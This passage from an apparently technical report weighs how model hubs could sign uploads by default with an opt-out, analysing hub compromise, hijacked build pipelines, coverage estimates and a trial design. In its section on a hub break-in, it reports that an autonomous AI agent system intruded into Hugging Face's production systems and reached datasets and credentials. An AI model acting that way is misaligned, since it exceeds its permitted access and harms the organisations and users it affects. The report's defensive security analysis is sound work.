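NVIDIA also signs models that it publishes but didn't create. It gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1, where a valid signature shows that NVIDIA released this copy, not that Meta did. Users following the instructions download NVIDIA's certificate from the same service that supplies the model. An intruder who controlled that service could replace both, so a careful user would download the certificate once and keep it.

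Kaggle's experiment provides less evidence, because OpenSSF doesn't report how many models were signed or how publishers reacted. The experiment does show a way to handle signing for laboratories whose members share an account, since the hub can keep a list of who may sign for each organisation. OpenSSF also describes the process as invisible to most users. That helps uptake, but publishers who don't know that their models are being signed haven't accepted or rejected signing.

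IBM's commitment covers the checkpoints of one generation, Granite 4.0. Later generations, and any corrected files IBM adds to earlier ones, will show more clearly whether it keeps signing.

Red Hat already distributes its own edition of the signing tool, but an undated internal request, *Implement Model Signing and Security Process*, shows that it still had to work out how to sign the models it packages for customers. The request covers models in a container format. It leaves open which technology to use, how much trust the signatures need to support, and how to automate the work for models that start out on Hugging Face. The request is only a plan and doesn't show that Red Hat has signed anything. Even a company with a security team and its own signing software had to settle these questions before it could start signing, which helps explain why so few individual publishers have started.

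## How an opt-out could be built for a model hub, and how to test it

A company that signs its own models controls every step from training to release. Cohere, a Canadian developer, was signing all its Command models on Hugging Face by October 2025, according to its *Securing AI supply chains* (2025). A hub that signs for other publishers has less control. It could sign on its own servers, in the library that publishers use to upload, or in a build pipeline, the automated service that prepares and uploads a release.

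| | Hub signs on receipt | Upload library signs | Build pipeline signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the publisher sees | A note on the model's page | A line in the terminal, sometimes a browser login | A step in the build record |
| Which uploads it reaches | All new ones | Those from a recent version of the library | Those from a connected build service |
| Where to opt out | Account or repository settings | A flag on the upload command | A line in the build configuration |
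| Changes a user can detect | Any after the hub signs | Any after the library hashes the files | Any after the build job signs |
| Main weakness | A break-in at the hub | An infected computer or stolen login | A hijacked build |

### On the hub's servers

If the hub signs models on receipt, publishers can upload as they do now. Once the last file arrives, the hub lists the files' hashes, signs the list and stores the result beside the model. In the Kaggle prototype, publishers kept their usual upload tools, according to OpenSSF. Every upload ends at the hub's servers, so models uploaded through a web form are signed too. The hub can also sign again after each edit, so that correcting a README doesn't leave the model with an invalid signature. But it would also sign an edit made by someone with a stolen access token.

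A hub shouldn't replace the signatures of publishers like Cohere with its own. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes that hubs verify any signature that comes with a model and sign only the models that arrive without one.

Google (2025) plans to build the signing library into hubs' upload systems. It recommends Sigstore partly for its public log, which can help publishers detect split-view attacks, in which a hub gives one user different files from everyone else. Google slightly overstates this benefit by saying the log rules out such attacks. If a hub signed a special copy for one user, the log would contain a second entry, but the publisher would have to look for it. A user who never checks the signature would accept whatever files the hub sent.

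### In the upload library

Many publishers already have a login that a library could use for signing. According to Hugging Face, `hf auth login` prints a web address and a short code, the publisher approves the request in a browser, and the program saves an access token that it later refreshes automatically. The library could use this login to get a signing certificate, hash the files on the publisher's computer, and print "Signed as my-account" before the upload starts. Hugging Face would first have to either get Sigstore to accept its logins or run a signing service itself.

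This arrangement lets users detect changes made at the hub, because the list of hashes exists before the hub receives anything. It doesn't cover publishers who upload through the website or with git, or who haven't updated the library. It also depends on how well publishers protect their computers, because the login token is stored in a folder there by default, according to Hugging Face's *Model sharing*.

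The Sigstore project would like models to be signed even earlier, when the training code calls `model.save()`. A signature at that point would reveal tampering between training and upload, which the other arrangements can't. But training code saves often. A run of 100,000 steps that saves every 1,000 steps would produce 100 signatures and 100 permanent log entries, though the publisher might release only the last version. The publisher would also have to sign again after adding a README. Signing at upload seems the better default for most people, with signing at save as an option for laboratories that worry about tampering by insiders.

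### In a build pipeline

Hugging Face's *published-from-gitlab*, a demonstration repository, has a working pipeline without signing:

1. Someone changes the project on GitLab, and GitLab gives the build job a short-lived token that identifies it.
2. The job exchanges this token at Hugging Face for another short-lived one, which permits uploads to that repository only.
3. The job uploads the model folder.

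To add signing, the job would need one more token, for the signing service, and one more command before the upload. The publisher wouldn't have to do anything after setting it up. But few researchers have such a pipeline, even though Hugging Face accepts uploads from GitHub, GitLab and custom build services.

A pipeline signature is also less informative for a model than for a software package. For software, the build job usually turns source code into the package, so its attestation can link the two. Large models train for days on a cluster, and the build job may only copy the finished weights to the hub. In that case, the signature identifies the job that copied the weights but doesn't show how they were produced.

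A hub could accept a signature from a pipeline or library when there is one, and sign all other files when it receives them. It would then have to label the two kinds of signature differently. Otherwise an intruder could delete a publisher's signature, let the hub add its own, and leave the page looking the same.

### One upload, one repository or the whole account

The scope of an opt-out matters most after something goes wrong. Suppose a publisher who will upload 50 models hits a signing error on the tenth and turns signing off to release it. If the opt-out covers only that upload, the other 49 models are signed. If it covers the whole account and the publisher never turns signing back on, only the first nine are. When signing fails, the hub should therefore offer to upload that one model unsigned without changing the account setting.

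On Hugging Face each model normally has its own repository, so a repository-wide opt-out covers one model and its later corrections. It would suit an author who wants no signature during anonymous review.

Some publishers need an account-wide switch to turn off signing. A volunteer with hundreds of conversions to upload shouldn't have to opt out each time, and a company may prefer to use only its own signatures. Without this switch, both would write the opt-out into their scripts, and the hub couldn't easily ask them about it later.

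An opt-out set in either the library or the hub also has to apply in both. If a publisher adds `--no-sign` to the upload command and the hub then signs the model on receipt, the opt-out has failed. A publisher who wanted to stay out of a permanent public log can't have the entry removed.

Under an opt-out rule, someone with a stolen access token could skip signing by setting one flag, and would probably prefer to, because signing leaves a log entry. The hub could email the owner whenever someone turns off signing in a repository that had it, and ask for a second proof of identity before an account-wide change. This would add perhaps a minute to opting out, a delay honest publishers would rarely face.

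### A break-in at the hub

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an intruder got into part of the company's production systems in July 2026 and reached some internal datasets and several credentials that its services use. The intruder was an autonomous AI agent system, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) links to OpenAI's own models. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, and it replaced the affected credentials.

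For almost every model on the site, users must rely on Hugging Face's own investigation for that finding. IBM's Granite 4.0 and Cohere's Command models are exceptions because their publishers signed them without using Hugging Face's systems. Anyone can check those files against the publisher's identity, whatever happened at the hub.

If Hugging Face had been signing every upload with its own key, users would have needed to know whether an intruder could have used that key. Someone who stole the key could alter a model and sign it again, and the altered model would pass the check. Keeping the key in special hardware would prevent copying, but someone who controlled the server that sends signing requests to the hardware could still misuse the key.

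Recovery would also be awkward, because replacing a long-lived key casts doubt on every signature it made, which by now could mean about three million models. The hub could sign them again with a new key, but it would also sign any altered model that the investigation had missed. Short-lived keys and a public log make recovery easier, since the hub can keep trusting signatures logged before the break-in. Hugging Face gained about 76,000 public models a month in early 2026, so a week-long intrusion would leave roughly 18,000 new models to recheck, as well as edits to old ones.

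What a signature reveals depends on which part of the hub the intruder controls:

| The intruder controls | Hub's signature | Publisher's signature, using the hub's login | Publisher's signature, using an outside login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored files only | Reveals the change | Reveals the change | Reveals the change |
| The hub's signing system | Doesn't reveal it | Reveals the change | Reveals the change |
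| The hub's login system | Doesn't reveal it | Doesn't, but the log has a new entry | Reveals the change |

The table assumes that users check signatures themselves and know which identity to expect. A hub's signature would protect users least if the hub itself had been compromised.

The strongest option is a signature under an outside login such as GitHub or Google, but this brings back the browser page and the personal email address that might make publishers opt out. Having the hub sign files on receipt reaches the most publishers but protects them least if the hub is compromised. It is still a sensible default to start with, provided the hub lets publishers add a stronger signature and doesn't claim that its own signature protects against a compromise of the hub.

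### A hijacked pipeline

On 11 May 2026 attackers took about six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of popular JavaScript libraries. They used the project's legitimate trusted-publisher connection and didn't modify its release workflow, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026). The malicious versions carried valid attestations.

*Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from SLSA, a project that grades the security of build services, explains how this was possible. Code from an outsider's proposed change ran inside TanStack's build service and left tampered files in a shared cache. The real release job later loaded those files, which let the attackers take the job's identity token and publish with it. The attestations named the correct repository, workflow and branch, so checking them could not have distinguished the malicious releases from legitimate ones.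 A downgrade check would not have helped either, because the evidence was no weaker than before.

npm's built-in attestations reach SLSA's Build Level 2, where a hosted service runs the build and signs a record of it. SLSA corrects several reports that these packages met Level 3, which also requires the service to prevent builds from influencing one another or accessing the signing credentials. A service that met those requirements would have blocked the route through the cache.

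On 29 May an attacker used a compromised GitHub account to insert malicious code into Red Hat's source repositories, and 32 npm packages were published with it. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms the account and the number of packages, and adds that none belonged to a released Red Hat product. It doesn't mention attestations, but Microsoft's *Preinstall persistence inside Red Hat npm Miasma credential stealing campaign* (2026) found over 90 malicious versions with "authentic provenance signatures". Better isolation would not have prevented this, because the malicious code was already in the source and even a perfectly isolated service would have built and signed it.

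Automatic signing on a model hub would have the same limit. If attackers take over the job that uploads a laboratory's models, the job will sign the attackers' weights, and users who trust the signature may be less careful than they would be without it.

Independent parties can check a software package, and sometimes a quantized model, for tampering by rebuilding it and comparing the result with the published file. Nobody will retrain a large model to check a release, and the weights would probably come out slightly different anyway. So a model hub needs other safeguards around the signature more than a package registry does.

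One of them takes little effort. TanStack's malicious releases came from two workflow runs that failed because the project's own tests caught a problem after the token was stolen. SLSA estimates that an alert for releases from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. A hub that receives uploads from build services could check for releases from failed runs too.

Another safeguard is human approval, as in npm's staged publishing. According to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, maintainers approve each version with a second login step. A maintainer who wasn't expecting 84 TanStack releases would presumably have questioned them. Approval offers little protection if maintainers approve releases out of habit, or if the malicious code is hidden in a release they expect. It also interrupts every release, so it seems better suited to a company's pipeline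 than to a student's first model.

### How many models would end up signed

A rough formula helps to compare these designs. For new uploads,

coverage = *r* × (1 − *o*) × [*f* + (1 − *f*) × *p*]

Here *r* is the share of uploads the default can reach, and *o* is the share of those uploads whose publishers opt out at the start. Of the uploads that remain, *f* is the share that are a publisher's first, and *p* is persistence, the share of later uploads that still have a signature. Nobody has measured these four numbers for a model hub, so the inputs below are illustrative.

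Suppose the default reaches 60% of uploads and 10% opt out.

| Share of first uploads | Coverage if persistence is 90% | Coverage if persistence is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 52% | 46% |
| 10% | 49% | 30% |

If most uploads are a publisher's first, persistence matters little. Cutting it from 90% to 50% lowers the signed share by about six percentage points, because there are few later uploads to lose. If first uploads make up only 10%, the same cut lowers it by about 19 points. First uploads could make up that small a share if the hub weighted uploads by downloads, since many popular models probably come from accounts that have published before.

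Reach often matters more than persistence. If 70% of uploads are first uploads and persistence is only 50%, raising reach from 60% to 100% would increase coverage from 46% to 77%. Signing on receipt could achieve that for new uploads, but signing in a library could not. A default that worked only in build pipelines and reached 10% of uploads would cover less than 9%, even with 90% persistence.

The formula overestimates coverage if publishers who upload many models opt out more often than others, as in the earlier invented hub, where most publishers signed but most models were unsigned. A hub should therefore count opt-outs by upload. If it wants to measure coverage by downloads, it should weight all four inputs by downloads.

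### A trial with new accounts

Schorlemmer and colleagues suggest that researchers test their findings together with the people who run registries. A hub could run such a test by randomly assigning new accounts to opt-in, opt-out or forced choice. New accounts are better than existing ones because their owners have no upload script that already includes or omits signing.

Every publisher would upload a first model under its assigned rule. When publishers in the opt-out group uploaded a second model, the hub would keep the default for a random half of them and remove it for the rest. Those without the default would have to answer yes or no to signing, with neither answer preselected. The forced-choice group would answer the same question again for its second model.

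Suppose the results for the second model looked like this (the figures are invented):

| Group | Second models with a signature |
|---|---|
| Opt-in | 12% |
| Forced choice | 55% |
| Opt-out, default removed | 63% |
| Opt-out, default kept | 88% |

The 55% is the best estimate of how many publishers want to sign when they have to decide. The two halves of the opt-out group had the same first experience, so the 25-point gap between 88% and 63% comes from the default remaining in place. Many of those publishers weren't choosing to sign and would stop if the hub asked them to choose. The remaining eight points, between 63% and 55%, come from having started with signing on, which could have created a habit or a lasting belief that the hub recommends signing.

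If the middle two groups came out equal, starting to sign would have had no effect of its own. A hub would then have to leave the default on, rather than switch it off after a year and expect people to continue. The hub could use the gap between 55% and 12% to estimate how many publishers would sign if asked but never turn signing on themselves.

Signing on receipt could spoil this part of the trial, because people who never notice that their first model is signed can't form a habit of signing. The hub should therefore show a short message at each signed upload, and afterwards ask a sample of publishers whether their model is signed.

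The number of accounts needed depends on the smallest difference the hub wants to detect. For two groups with signing rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual approximation is

*n* per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 80% against 85%,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 900

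Detecting a difference between 80% and 82% would take about 6,000 publishers per group. The difference between opt-in and opt-out is likely to be large enough to detect with a few hundred per group.

Only publishers who upload a second model count toward these 900. The opt-out group splits in two, so the trial needs four groups of 900, or 3,600 returning publishers. If 70% of uploads are first uploads, there are 30 later uploads for every 70 publishers, so at most 43% of publishers ever return. The hub would therefore have to enrol at least 8,400 new accounts. At Hugging Face's recent growth, enrolment would take about five weeks if one new model in ten came from a new publisher, but waiting for second models could take a year.

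Members of one laboratory copy each other's scripts, so where the hub can identify organisations, it should assign all members of an organisation to the same group. The trial would then need more accounts. If accounts came in clusters of five and the correlation within a cluster were 0.2, the number required would rise by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 1,600 per group.

The trial could also mislead if one rule drove publishers away. For example, if people who disliked signing left the opt-out group after their first model, those who returned would seem unusually willing to sign. The comparison within the opt-out group would still be fair, because the hub splits that group in half only when publishers return. For the other comparisons, the hub would have to check that similar shares of each group returned. It should also record errors separately from refusals and commit in advance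 to publishing the results, because failed trials of nudges often go unpublished.

npm may already have data for a rougher version of this trial. npm's *Trusted publishers* sets out three successive rules for staged publishing:

- Configurations from before 20 May 2026 still publish directly.
- For those from between then and 3 September, the maintainer had to choose which kinds of publishing to allow.
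- Newer ones allow staged publishing by default, and the maintainer can add direct publishing.

npm could compare maintainers who set up a package in the last week of August with those who did so in the second week of September. The two groups should be much alike, unless some people knew about the change and rushed or waited. A large difference in how many use direct publishing would be good evidence that a default changes a security setting among people who release software. npm doesn't appear to have published the counts. Staged publishing is more intrusive than signing, so if most maintainers kept it, a quieter default would probably do at least as well.

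### Requiring signatures instead

Schorlemmer and colleagues recommend requiring signatures, based on Maven Central's record. No registry in their study both required signatures and provided a dedicated signing tool, and they predict that doing both would produce many good-quality signatures. The prediction is reasonable, given the results of Maven Central's rule and Docker Hub's tool.

The effect of a signing mandate for models depends on who signs. If the hub signs files on receipt, it can sign every new upload without rejecting any, and a mandate means removing the opt-out. With the illustrative figures above, that would cover the 10% who opt out and any who stop later. It would also prevent a thief from uploading unsigned files.

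Under mandatory signing, publishers with a good reason to stay out of a public log would have to leave the hub or upload under another name. The hub would also lose the information that opt-outs provide. If 500 accounts turn signing off in one afternoon, its operators know that they have broken something, whereas under a mandate the same publishers might only complain or leave.

A mandate on publishers' own signatures would be much harder to introduce. In the first example, an opt-out covers 52% of uploads, so a mandate would produce more signed uploads as long as fewer than 48% of uploads moved to other hubs or never appeared. But counting only signatures understates the harm of a mandate, because a model that leaves Hugging Face also loses its malware scans. Schorlemmer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers on Hugging Face have little incentive to follow secure engineering practices,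 so a mandate might drive some of them away.

Signing failures would also do more harm under a mandate. If signing failed for one upload in 1,000, Hugging Face would block about 76 new models a month. An outage of the signing service would block every upload, including a repair to a dangerous model. Under an opt-out, the hub could accept the files and sign them later.

A publisher could instead tell the hub to refuse unsigned uploads to its own repositories, much as crates.io lets maintainers refuse uploads that use a stored token. Someone who stole the publisher's access token then couldn't skip signing, and removing the rule would require a second login step. The publisher's users would also have good reason to treat a missing signature as a warning sign.

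Companies that run models can also set their own requirements. Kliukovkin describes an add-on for Kubernetes, a system for running software on many servers. The add-on checks a model's signature before the program using the model starts, but only if the company has labelled that program for checking, so it too is opt-in. A company could label all its programs and refuse unsigned models on its own servers, even if the hub allows them.

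A hub that still wanted a mandate could limit it to the small share of models that receive nearly all the downloads. Many of their publishers have engineers who can deal with a failed signature. The hub could give these publishers several months' notice and keep the opt-out for everyone else. Running the default first would be wise, because a year of ordinary uploads would show how often signing fails before a failure could stop anyone from publishing.
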